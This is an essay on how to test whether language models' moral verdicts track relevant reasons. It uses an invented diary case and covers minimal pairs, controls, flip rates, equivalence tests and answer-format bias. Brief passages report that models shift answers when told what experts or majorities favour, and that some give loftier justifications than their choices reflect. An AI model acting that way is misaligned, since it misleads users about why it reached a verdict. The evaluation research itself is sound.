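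Fischer and Ravizza set a much higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. Coates and Swenson (2012) illustrate the difference with two examples in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*. Recognition has to follow an understandable pattern. Eric regards a price of $1,000 for a Super Bowl ticket as a reason not to buy one, but not a price of $1,001 or $5,000, so he hasn't grasped why price matters. Marcia, who is depressed, fails to collect a friend from the airport, but she meets the standard for acting because she would have left her flat for a million dollars or to escape a fire. One such scenario is enough, although Michael McKenna has argued for requiring more than one.

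This low standard makes sense for responsibility, because people who ignore good reasons are often to blame for it. It would be a poor standard for moral verdicts, because a model could meet it by excusing Dana when her flatmate is about to die, while ignoring permission and motive in every other version. A verdict is a judgement about reasons, so the pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require for recognition is the better standard. If a 10% risk of suicide softens the verdict on Dana, a 50% risk should soften it at least as much. A single minimal pair can't show whether a model has this pattern or one like Eric's.

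To hold the mechanism fixed in a language model, the experimenter has to use the same model, settings and instructions for both versions. If the model writes a reasoning trace for one version but not the other, the verdicts may differ only because different mechanisms produced them.

It is disputed whether the theory applies to these systems at all. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that weak reasons-responsiveness is enough for an artificial agent, and that current models arguably display some. Keshet thinks that a model's outputs come from a probabilistic mapping learned from data and aren't guided by reasons. The two-part test doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because it concerns only whether verdicts depend on relevant features in a sensible pattern. A model could pass it without being responsible for anything.

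### The right change for the wrong reason

Even a sensible pattern might have the wrong source. Philosophers discuss a similar problem under the name *moral worth*, the credit a person deserves for doing the right thing. Arpaly's *Moral Worth* (2002) takes up Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is profitable. The prices are right, but the grocer deserves no credit because his reason for setting them isn't what makes them right. On Arpaly's account, praiseworthy people do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Markovits's *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010) defends a similar view, on which the reasons that move a person must coincide with the reasons that justify the act.

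A language model could resemble the grocer by following a proxy. Suppose it judges Dana less harshly when the flatmate says "You can read it". The model might be responding to the permission, the phrase or the friendly tone. To separate these, the experimenter can keep the phrase and add that Dana had threatened the flatmate with eviction. A model that follows the phrase will still excuse Dana. A similar test would expose the grocer, who would stop charging fair prices if honesty lost him money.

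Arpaly also imagines a world in which the profit motive reliably produces right actions, and thinks the grocer would deserve no more credit there. Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, agrees that even extreme reliability is not enough, because the link between motive and rightness is not a matter of what the person would do in other circumstances. This is a serious objection to premise 4. Paired cases show only what a model's verdict would be in other circumstances, so if Singh's view carries over to models, giving the right verdicts on any number of pairs would not amount to responding for the right reasons. The pairs can still be good evidence that a model does so, especially because an experimenter can invent stories that separate features which always go together in real life.

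Both halves of the test help detect wrong reasons. Arpaly describes an extremist, Ron, who would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is a fellow Jew and he thinks killing is wrong only when the victim is Jewish. He does the right thing because he wants to do right, but the feature that moves him is irrelevant. A test of invariance would reveal this by changing Tamara's ethnicity. In Singh's example, Anna tells a friend a painful truth because she cares about honesty and not at all about the friend's feelings. Telling the truth happens to be right, but a test of sensitivity would reveal her mistake by gradually making the truth more painful and less useful.

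Another of Singh's characters, a surgeon, saves a stranger from a snakebite because saving lives interests him, but he sees nothing morally significant in it. Varying the number of lives at stake wouldn't distinguish him from a surgeon with moral concern, so the test doesn't help here. Singh denies the first surgeon moral credit, but a person who only wants reliable advice might not care about the difference.

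Premise 4 also leaves out some real responses. Suppose Dana has permission and her flatmate is in danger, and either fact would be enough to excuse her. The verdict would have been the same without either one alone. To find out whether permission has any effect, the experimenter has to remove the danger from both versions first.

### Changing one's mind when no fact has changed

The hardest changes to classify are those in which a person rightly reaches a new view of the same facts. The philosopher Iris Murdoch gives an example in *The Idea of Perfection*, an essay in The Yale Review. A mother, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She treats her daughter-in-law, D, impeccably but privately finds her undignified and juvenile. Later M suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy and decides to look again. Gradually, she comes to see D as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. We can suppose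 that D has since emigrated or died, so only M has changed.

Murdoch wants the reader to approve of M, but admits that such a change would be hard to judge in real life. M might be moved by justice or love, or she might just be reluctant to think her son made a mistake. Some observers would say she was deluding herself.

The four premises give the wrong result here. D has the same features before and after, so by premise 1 D deserves the same verdict. By premises 2 and 3, something irrelevant changed M's verdict and M wasn't responding to reasons. The same argument would rule out all moral progress through reflection. The mistake is in premise 2, which leaves out the possibility of overlooking something. M could have overlooked features that D had all along, and then changed her verdict because she noticed them.

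The same thing can happen in a conversation with a model. Suppose Dana reads the diary because her flatmate has seemed low for weeks, and the model's first verdict is that this was acceptable. The user replies that the flatmate was only out for the evening, so Dana could have waited and asked her how she was. The model changes its verdict to "wrong". The flatmate's absence that evening was already in the story, so the user pointed out something relevant without adding any facts. The model might have changed its verdict because of this point, but it might equally have done so because someone disagreed with it. Comparing two versions of the story can't distinguish these explanations, so the experimenter also has to vary the argument.

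| What changes | Example | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The user makes the same point more bluntly | Move towards "wrong", as before |
| Speaker | A professor makes the point, or a friend of Dana's | Move towards "wrong", as before |
| Conclusion | The user argues just as fluently that Dana did right, but points to nothing in the story | Stay put |
| The fact behind the argument | The flatmate is unreachable for a month, but the user still argues that Dana could have asked her that evening | Stay put |

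The last row is the most informative, because it brings back the minimal pair. Let $w(c)$ be the probability of the verdict "wrong" for story $c$, and let $w(c,a)$ be that probability after argument $a$. The effect of the argument is

$$s(c,a) = w(c,a) - w(c)$$

If the argument works by pointing to a feature, $s$ should be positive when the story contains that feature and close to zero when it doesn't. A rise from 0.3 to 0.7 in the original story would be encouraging if the probability stayed at 0.2 in the story with the unreachable flatmate. If the probability rose by 0.4 in that story too, the argument would probably affect the model's verdict whether or not it was true of the case.

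The other rows need some care. A speaker's identity can matter when the listener has to take a claim on trust, but anyone can check the story to see whether Dana could have waited. If there are good arguments on both sides, a model can reasonably change its verdict and then change it back, but its final verdict shouldn't depend on which side spoke last. An experimenter can also change the facts so that the same consideration supports the opposite conclusion. If it counts against Dana that she could have asked her flatmate that evening, it should count somewhat in her favour if she couldn't have reached the flatmate for a month.

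M's case shows why the demand about wording has limits. Her change of view consisted largely of replacing words like "undignified" with words like "spontaneous", so there may be no neutral way to restate what she discovered. One can still ask whether she would find the same manners spontaneous in a neighbour's daughter-in-law. If she wouldn't, even after someone pointed out the similarity, she was probably protecting her opinion of her son's marriage. Love for her son might have made her look harder at D, but what she then saw should count equally in anyone else.

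### The selective reasoner

A person can cite only good reasons for a conclusion they reached for other reasons. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, asked people whether it was permissible to sacrifice an innocent man to save a larger number. Political liberals were more likely to endorse consequentialism, the view that results determine what is right, when the man had a stereotypically White American name than when he had a stereotypically Black one. More conservative participants did not show this difference. Consequentialism is a respectable reason for an answer, and only the comparison between names suggests that it wasn't the liberals' whole reason.

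Expertise may do little to prevent rationalization. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the order of the scenarios also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, which suggests that some chose principles to fit judgements they had already made. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis think rationalization probably pervades the work of philosophers and moral psychologists.

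A simple calculation shows how a selective reasoner can pass both halves of the test. Let $F$ be the total weight of the reasons in Dana's favour and $A$ the weight of those against her. A fair reasoner excuses her if $F - A$ is above zero. A selective one who wants to excuse her discounts the objections and uses

$$F - kA, \qquad 0 < k < 1$$

With $F = 4$ and $A = 6$, the fair total is −2, so Dana acted wrongly. With $k = 0.5$, the selective reasoner's total is +1, so it excuses her. The diary's colour appears in neither formula, so the selective reasoner is invariant to it. Adding a reason in Dana's favour raises the total and adding an objection lowers it, so the selective reasoner is also sensitive in the right directions.

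To detect the bias, an experimenter must vary whatever determines $k$, such as what the user wants to hear. This is why Tennant and colleagues argue that examining a model's justification in a single conversation can't distinguish sound reasoning from skilled rationalization. The relevant facts may be the same in both. Howard's *The Goals of Moral Worth* makes a similar point about an altruist and an egoist who give to charity. They are both moved by the fact that the gift will help people in need, but the egoist's goal is the pleasure she gets from helping. Similarly, permission might soften a model's verdict because it removes an objection, or because it provides an excuse that the user was hoping for.

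If $k$ never varies, paired cases won't reveal it. But then the reasoner may not be biased at all, since someone who sincerely gives privacy half the usual weight would return the same verdicts.

Stated reasons don't resolve the uncertainty, because they can be better or worse than the real ones. Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to hand over his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but finds he can't. On Arpaly's reading, Huck is responding to the fact that Jim is a person like himself, though he doesn't recognise this as a moral reason and accuses himself of weakness. The reverse occurs in language models. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded the answers of 13 models by stages of moral development and found that some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices.

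### Necessary, but not sufficient

An invariance failure is strong evidence that a change is illegitimate, provided the experimenter has allowed for noise, close calls and hints in the added text. If two cases contain the same reasons, a difference between the verdicts can't be a response to a difference in reasons, so invariance is a necessary condition for a legitimate change between cases. For a change within a conversation, the necessary condition is the restated one, that the revision depends on what the argument points out. Failing either condition doesn't imply that both verdicts are incorrect. If swapping two options turns "wrong" into "acceptable", one of those verdicts may still be correct. A sensitivity failure supports an even narrower conclusion, because a model that ignores consent may respond well to danger.

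Passing is not sufficient, as the selective reasoner shows, but it can be evidence. The evidence is stronger when a model doing something else would be less likely to pass. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that template-like answers would pass their own invariance test. Adding permission to Dana's story is also a weak test if the rival explanation is that the model follows the phrase "You can read it". If the two explanations start out equally likely, and either kind of model would pass 90% of the time, a pass leaves them equally likely. Suppose the experimenter adds the eviction threat, and a phrase-following model would now pass only 10% of the time, while a model responding to real permission would still pass 90% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the model is responding to real permission from 50% to 90%.

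The test also assumes a list of relevant features, but it doesn't assume a correct verdict. Tennant and colleagues call their scoring "values-agnostic" because they judge only whether a model's answers stay consistent. This lets researchers test models on dilemmas that nobody has resolved, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong. A mistake in the list is worse, because it can reverse the result. Suppose a model excuses Dana only when the flatmate is her sister. An experimenter who thinks sisters have a weaker claim to privacy from each other would count this as sensitivity, while one who thinks kinship is irrelevant here would count it as a failure of invariance.

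## How minimal pairs are built and scored

After listing the features that matter in Dana's case, an experimenter changes one of them and nothing else. Two versions of a case that differ in a single feature form a *minimal pair*. Good pairs are hard to write because almost any change to a story also changes something else in it, and because changing any word can shift a model's verdict.

### Writing the pair

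The experimenter first chooses a base case, which should be a story that is unlikely to be in the model's training data. The model's verdict on the story should also be able to shift in the expected direction. For example, adding permission to the story can't soften a verdict that is already "acceptable".

Next, the experimenter names the feature to change and both of its values. "Consent" alone is too vague, because the change could be from silence to permission or from refusal to permission. Reading the diary is worse after an explicit refusal than after silence, so changing refusal to permission should produce a larger effect. Suppose the experimenter chooses that change and writes three versions of one sentence.

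| Version | What the flatmate has told Dana | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | "You can't read my diary" | |
| Target edit | "You can read my diary" | Move towards acceptable |
| Control edit | "You can't read my journal" | Stay put |

Two versions of a phrase are less likely to differ in unintended ways when the edit between them is small. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Both phrases in a pair had the same number of tokens, and neither contained a word that the scoring counted as an answer.

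A small edit to a sentence can greatly change its meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changed one letter to turn cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" into cutting it off "to shave him". In another item, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When the edit replaced those things with food for their children, the average human rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed (3.70 to 3.81). A model's rating can evidently fail to reflect a morally important change when most of the sentence stays the same.

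Researchers then have to check that each edit changed only the intended feature. Liga and colleagues had five annotators rate 242 pairs without knowing which category each pair belonged to. Before collecting ratings, they decided to keep a pair only if at least four of the five picked the intended version as better and saw the intended kind of standard at stake. They also set limits in advance on how moral the difference could seem. They kept 227 pairs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a language model write their edits. Two reviewers checked a sample of 100 by hand, and 94% passed every check.

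When language models edit a text, they often also tidy its grammar or alter its tone. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying reward models (models that score answers during training), deals with this by rewriting twice. In Dana's case, a language model would rewrite the refusal story as a permission story, then turn that rewrite back into a refusal story. The experimenter would compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. Because the model wrote both, changes that rewriting always makes should largely cancel out.

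### Controls, repeats and predictions

The control edit shows how much the verdict moves when the text changes but its meaning doesn't. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. The model also changed 14.1% of its answers when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the 14.9% figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

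The control edit should change as much text as the target edit. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing from 5% to 60%, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate on one question about patient care rose from 6% to 14%. A one-word target edit would seem to have little effect if the control rewrote half the story.

Yang and colleagues also tested the procedure. They swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", which should change nearly every answer. The swap changed 87% of answers for the 8B model and 96% for the 70B model. Raising the patient's age by a year, which is irrelevant to that question, had almost no effect beyond that of a paraphrase. Kilov and colleagues similarly point out that an irrelevant detail too weak to distract any model can't show that a particular model is robust.

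The experimenter also has to balance the answer format. If "wrong" is option A in half the prompts and option B in the other half, and each label comes first equally often, a preference for a letter or a position cancels out in the average. That makes four formats for each version of the story. With eight repeats of each format, Dana's three versions need 96 calls to the model.

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) used eight repeats per comparison, half in each order, with five model families including GPT-5.2. They also reran every unaltered prompt to measure noise. Choice rates drifted by an average of 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, while the short cues under study shifted those rates by 12 to 18 points.

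Finally, the experimenter writes down the expected direction of each change before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to find a pattern in noise and invent a reason for it. In the pilot study for *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which had six to twelve scenarios in each family, one kind of harm seemed to have a larger effect than another. The pattern disappeared in the full study, and the paper reports it as noise.

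### What an edit brings with it

An edit can pass all these checks and still change more than the intended feature. If Dana's flatmate has said "You can read my diary", a reader will probably guess that the two are close friends, so the situation the reader imagines changes in friendship as well as permission. Friendship might soften the verdict by itself, perhaps because the intrusion seems less hostile.

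Survey experiments have the same problem. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example of a story about a country that is developing nuclear weapons. Calling the country "a democracy" makes people more likely to think it is in Europe, so a difference in their support for attacking it may have nothing to do with democracy. The comparison is fair only if both versions of the story leave readers with the same beliefs about everything else, which the paper calls *information equivalence*. Dafoe and colleagues found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed.

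Language models make similar inferences. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes an experiment in which a product's price rose from $5 to $8 and the model answered as though competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) attributes such effects to ambiguity in the prompt, which does not indicate that an experimenter is varying one detail and holding the rest fixed.

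Dafoe and colleagues recommend a *placebo test*, in which the experimenter asks about a background fact that the edit should not have changed. For Dana, the experimenter can ask the model how close the flatmates are, once after the refusal story and once after the permission story. If the answers differ, the edit has changed the implied friendship as well as the permission.

Among the possible remedies, asking people to consider the story in the abstract didn't help in Dafoe and colleagues' experiments. Stating the background fact did, but only with that fact and others closely tied to it. For example, if both stories say that the flatmates barely know each other, the reader may still infer from the permission that the diary contains nothing private. Stating a fact also draws attention to it, as *From Prompts to Constructs* warns.

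The remaining remedy is to let chance decide the feature within the story. For example, the flatmate might be taking a psychology course in which every student draws a card that says whether to let a flatmate read her diary. Permission then indicates little about the friendship. Dafoe and colleagues found that such designs tended to even out all the background beliefs they measured, but raised other problems. Here, for instance, permission that depends on a card may count for less than permission the flatmate decided to give.

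### Crossed designs

An experimenter can also deliberately vary a feature that may be changing along with the one being tested. In a *crossed* design, every value of one feature appears with every value of the other. Crossing permission with friendship gives four stories. Each number in the invented results below is $w$, the probability that the model returns "wrong".

| | Refusal | Permission | Effect of permission |
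|---|---|---|---|
| Barely know each other | 0.85 | 0.45 | −0.40 |
| Close friends | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.40 |

Suppose the original pair, which didn't mention friendship, gave 0.80 for refusal and 0.30 for permission. The apparent effect was −0.50, but the crossed design puts the effect of permission at −0.40. Friendship could account for the rest. It lowers $w$ by 0.20, so if permission raises the chance that the model treats the flatmates as close friends from 25% to 75%, then

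$$-0.50 = -0.40 + (0.75 - 0.25) \times (-0.20)$$

A third feature, whether Dana has threatened her flatmate with eviction, doubles the number of stories to eight. Permission should lower $w$ in the four stories without a threat and make little or no difference in the other four. Researchers can therefore use a crossed design to test whether the features' effects are additive, which they would have to assume with a single pair.

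Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, cross the type of device with the humidity of the room to rule out shortcuts. They ask whether a humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, then ask the same about a dehumidifier. A model that always approves of humidifiers gets half the questions wrong, and so does one that approves of any device when the room is dry. Crossing the flatmate's words with the threat similarly shows whether a model is merely following the phrase "You can read my diary".

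Testing every combination of $k$ features with two values each takes $2^k$ stories. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) crossed five paraphrases with five levels of stakes and three versions of the facts, which made 75 versions of each scenario. This required 3,500 calls per model and limited the study to three scenarios.

### Flips, shifts and noise

The simplest score is the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the verdict differs between the two versions. If $v_i$ and $v'_i$ are the verdicts on the two versions of case $i$, and there are $N$ cases, then

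$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } v_i \neq v'_i}{N}$$

The experimenter should calculate the noise floor in the same way, from two runs of the same prompt. If each verdict is the majority of three answers, the experimenter should compare one majority of three with another. Single answers would give a higher floor, because two answers from a model that answers "wrong" with probability $w$ disagree with probability $2w(1-w)$, which is 18% when $w$ is 0.9 and 50% when $w$ is 0.5.

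In an invented example, an experimenter makes one irrelevant and one relevant edit to each of 100 dilemmas like Dana's. The experimenter predicts that the relevant edit will reverse the verdict in 80 of them and only soften it in the other 20.

| Comparison | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repeat | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| Irrelevant edit | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Relevant edit, reversal expected | 60 of 80 | 75% |

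The model flipped its verdict on 12% of the irrelevant edits, but it would have flipped on about 8% without them, so the edits account for roughly four percentage points. Its flip rate on the relevant edits was far above that 8% baseline. It still missed 20 expected reversals, which a report on its stability alone would leave out.

The right comparison depends on the question. If the irrelevant edits changed the diary's colour and equally long paraphrases flip 11% of verdicts, we have little evidence that colour in particular affects the model. The model may still fail the invariance requirement, because a paraphrase shouldn't change a verdict either. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests on Llama models, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the noise from repeated sampling, but 12 of those were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

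The flip rate also doesn't show whether answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models, including GPT-4o, that experts or most people favoured a certain answer. On factual questions, the models changed wrong answers to right ones 40% of the time, and right answers to wrong ones 32% of the time. On moral questions, both rates were 37%. "Right" means matching a benchmark's label, and the models matched the moral labels only 50% of the time before any pressure, so those labels may be a poor guide to which changes were improvements.

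A *graded shift* measures how far the verdict moved and in which direction. It can be the change in $w$ or, as in Blandfort and colleagues' work, the change in its log-odds, $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$. When a model's probability of "wrong" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, its verdict has usually not flipped, but something has still affected it. In Yang and colleagues' test of Qwen3-32B on professional biographies, changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" rather than "nurse" by about 0.5, a clear bias, but the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for a paraphrase.

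### Borderline cases

The same influence can flip one verdict and leave another almost untouched. Huang models a forced choice with a logistic curve. Here $\theta$ is again the act's rating minus the alternative's, and $m$ is the push that a framing gives in one direction or the other. The probability that the model chooses the act is

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $s$ is the width of the curve. A small $s$ means that the choice switches abruptly as $\theta$ passes zero.

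Suppose both $s$ and $m$ are 0.1. A nearly balanced case has $\theta = 0.05$, and a clear one has $\theta = 0.5$.

| $\theta$ | Probability when pushed against | Probability when pushed towards | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 2 |

The push is the same in both rows, but only the first case is likely to flip. This model would look almost unaffected by framing if it were tested on clear cases, and erratic if it were tested on close ones. Two models can also have different flip rates on the same dilemmas only because more of those dilemmas are close calls for one of them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts flipped most often on cases where a model already gave inconsistent verdicts.

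In principle, log-odds show that the effect is equal, since they change by $2m/s$ in both rows, but they are hard to measure for clear cases. In 100 calls, the model would reject the act about twice under one framing and probably not at all under the other, which is too few rejections to estimate either probability well. It's better to include cases with a range of starting points and report how close each one was to the point where the verdict changes.

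Some of the 20 missed reversals may also be cases that started too far from the borderline to flip, and measuring the shift on a graded scale would show this.

### Showing that nothing changed

In the invented results, irrelevant edits produced four percentage points more flips than plain repeats. If we treat the two sets of 100 as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 12 points, which includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant. This doesn't show that the model is invariant, since the same data are compatible with an excess of 12 points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference.

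*Equivalence testing* puts the burden of proof on the claim that any difference is negligible. The experimenter sets a margin in advance, say 5 points, and then tries to reject two hypotheses: that the true difference is +5 points or more, and that it is −5 points or less. Both are rejected at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and 5. Here the interval runs from −3 to 11, so the test does not establish equivalence.

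*Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026), which studies automatic scores for peer reviews, combines this test with an ordinary test for a difference, which gives four possible results.

| | Shown to be within the margin | Not shown to be within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Difference detected | Real but negligible | Real and possibly important |
| No difference detected | Invariant for practical purposes | Inconclusive |

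The invented results belong in the bottom right corner. With 2,000 dilemmas in each set and the same flip rates, the 90% interval would narrow to between 2.4 and 5.6 points. The difference would then be detectable. It would also be negligible if the margin had been 10 points, but not if it had been 5. *NOLLI* (2026) found differences that were both detectable and negligible when it compared models on English and Korean puzzles. Four models differed detectably between the languages, but by no more than 4.8 points, well inside the paper's margin of 10.

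A claim of invariance is always relative to a margin, and the wider the margin, the easier the claim is to support. If the experimenter can't defend any margin, it is more honest to report how large an effect the study could have missed. For example, *Principled Under Pressure* reports that its comparison between kinds of harm could detect only differences in rate of about 0.40 or more, where the maximum rate is 1.

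### Counting dilemmas, not calls

An easier way to get 2,000 answers is to put each of the 100 dilemmas to the model 20 times. This measures the model's verdicts on those 100 precisely but provides little information about how it would treat a new dilemma. *GYROval* (2026) calls the error of treating repeats as independent cases *pseudoreplication*, a term from the statistics of experiments.

The *design effect* measures the loss. If each dilemma gets $n$ answers and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same dilemma, then

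$$\text{effective sample size} = \frac{\text{number of answers}}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If a model answers each of 100 stories 20 times, and answers to the same story have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 answers carry about as much information as 190 independent ones. If the model always repeats itself, they carry only as much as 100. Related stories also reduce the effective sample size, so a set in which Dana reads a diary, a letter and a text message contains fewer than three independent dilemmas. Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per group and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample is only 29% of the nominal one.

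*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the confidence interval according to how strongly the answers within a group agree. These are unreliable when there are few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. In simulations of small, grouped question sets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. Huang made 1.35 million calls but treats the dilemma as the unit of analysis, so each comparison has at most 18 cases.

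### One score for both halves

A flip rate for irrelevant edits and another for relevant ones still leave two numbers to compare. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines them. A *hit* is a change of verdict in the right direction after a relevant edit, and a *false alarm* is a change after an irrelevant one. If $H$ and $FA$ are their rates, and $z$ converts a rate into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

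$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(FA)\right]$$

$d'$ measures how well the model separates relevant edits from irrelevant ones, and the *criterion* $c$ measures its overall tendency to keep its verdict. Dong and colleagues use these formulas for decisions about when to act, but they apply equally well to moral pairs.

| Invented model | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
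|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the earlier example | 75% | 12% | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| A more changeable model | 95% | 42% | 1.85 | −0.72 |
| A model that hardly ever changes | 1% | 1% | 0 | 2.33 |
| A model that nearly always changes | 99% | 99% | 0 | −2.33 |

The two extreme models score zero on $d'$, as they should. The first two models have the same $d'$ but need different corrections, since one misses a quarter of the relevant changes and the other reacts to almost half of the irrelevant ones. Dong and colleagues found a similar pair of real models on a test of when to use a software tool. Gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool and Phi-3.5-mini used it most of the time, but their accuracy was nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.64.

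A high $d'$ may also reflect an easy test, in which the relevant edits are blatant and the irrelevant ones trivial. Close calls add both misses and false alarms, which lowers $d'$. The formula assumes that the model's internal evidence is equally spread out for both kinds of edit. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured confidence in answers and found unequal spreads in every model tested. If the spreads are unequal, $d'$ depends partly on the criterion, and the equal scores in the first two rows might not mean equal discrimination.

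Libert and colleagues combine the halves differently, by multiplying four scores and taking the fourth root. *Stability* measures how little the choice varies between paraphrases, after subtracting the variation that sampling alone would produce. *Monotonicity* measures how consistently the choice moves in one direction as the stakes rise. It is the net movement divided by the total movement, so choice rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 at five levels score 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 before a correction for noise. *Decisiveness* is high when the rates are far from 0.5. *Pareto viability* comes from versions of the story in which everyone affected wants the same option and the relevant authorities allow it.

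A model that always acts the same way gets full marks on the first three scores. But the shared preference is for acting in half of the versions used for the fourth score and for not acting in the other half, so the model matches it only half the time. Its fourth score is therefore zero, which makes the product zero too. The overall score doesn't depend on which defensible option a model prefers. In a scenario about a bank's data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details and scored 0.81, while Kimi K2.6 usually withheld them and scored 0.80. Decisiveness is the most questionable component, because it penalises a model that in effect chooses at random between two equally good options.

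### Training on the test

Developers can use edited pairs for training as well as testing. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward model on edited answers so that its scores depend only on the qualities that make an answer good. This kind of training might improve moral verdicts too, but it invalidates the test if the test pairs resemble the training pairs. A model could learn that "You can read my diary" calls for a milder verdict and that a change of colour calls for none, and then pass every pair of that kind without taking consent into account.

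Libert and colleagues worry that training on their score might push models towards rigid rules with a list of exceptions, since a firm preference is probably the easiest way to score well on stability, monotonicity and decisiveness. They don't know whether this would happen, and suggest using the score only to evaluate models, not to reward them.

Keeping some pairs secret helps, but secret pairs may still be easy if they follow a familiar template. A harder test changes the role that a familiar feature usually plays, as in the stories where a threat cancels the permission or the diary's colour shows what is inside.

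## Changes caused by wording, answer labels and order

The simplest test of invariance changes only how the experimenter asks about Dana's story. Models' verdicts change with the letter beside an answer, the order of the options and neutral rewording, though almost everyone agrees that none of these has any bearing on what Dana did. It is less clear whether the moral judgment itself is unstable or the question format distorts a stable one.

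### What a "no" can mean

Suppose a model is asked "Do you approve of Dana reading the diary?" and, in a separate session, "Do you oppose Dana reading the diary?" A model that is against the act should answer "no" and then "yes", but Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that models often give the same answer to both. A model may answer "no" to any yes/no question because of the word itself or its position at the end of the prompt, rather than because of its verdict.

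Between June and August 2026, Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 established dilemmas under 23 settings, varying the wording, answer labels and order separately. Each dilemma is a choice between an action with better consequences and one that follows a moral rule. Dana's case involves the same conflict if she reads the diary to find out whether her flatmate is in danger.

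Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model's answer favours reading the diary when "yes" is the favourable word, as it is for "Do you approve?" Let $p_-$ be the same probability when "no" is the favourable word, as it is for "Do you oppose?" Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

If a lean towards one word raises one probability as much as it lowers the other, the lean cancels out of the sum, so $z$ estimates the model's stance. The stance cancels out of the difference, so $b$ estimates the lean. $b$ is positive for a lean towards "yes" and negative for a lean towards "no".

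| Invented model | $p_+$ ("yes" to "approve?") | $p_-$ ("no" to "oppose?") | Stance $z$ | Bias $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly against, no lean | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Mildly against, leans to "no" | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Answers "no" to nearly everything | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.96 |

The cancellation fails in the last row, where the lean is so strong that $z$ is about 0 whatever the model would write about Dana in its own words.

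To separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position, Huang asked both questions again with "no" printed before "yes". Changing the order reverses the effect of position on $b$ but does not change the effect of the word. The average of the two values of $b$ therefore gives the effect of the word, and half their difference gives the effect of position.

The word "yes" is still tied to the affirmative verdict. Huang separated the word from the verdict with prompts that asked for "A" or "B" instead of "yes" or "no". He varied which letter meant yes, which option came first and whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". Averaging over all eight combinations isolates any tendency to choose the affirmative verdict, whichever letter stands for it.

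### Opposite faults in two models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest bias in the ordinary yes/no comparison, at −0.91. A consistent model's rates of "yes" to the two questions add up to 100%, but Sonnet 4.5's added up to 9% because it answered "no" to nearly everything. The word "no" accounts for −0.70 of the bias and its place at the end of the prompt for −0.21. Repeating the question would not have exposed the bias, since Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time when Huang sent identical prompts again about two weeks later.

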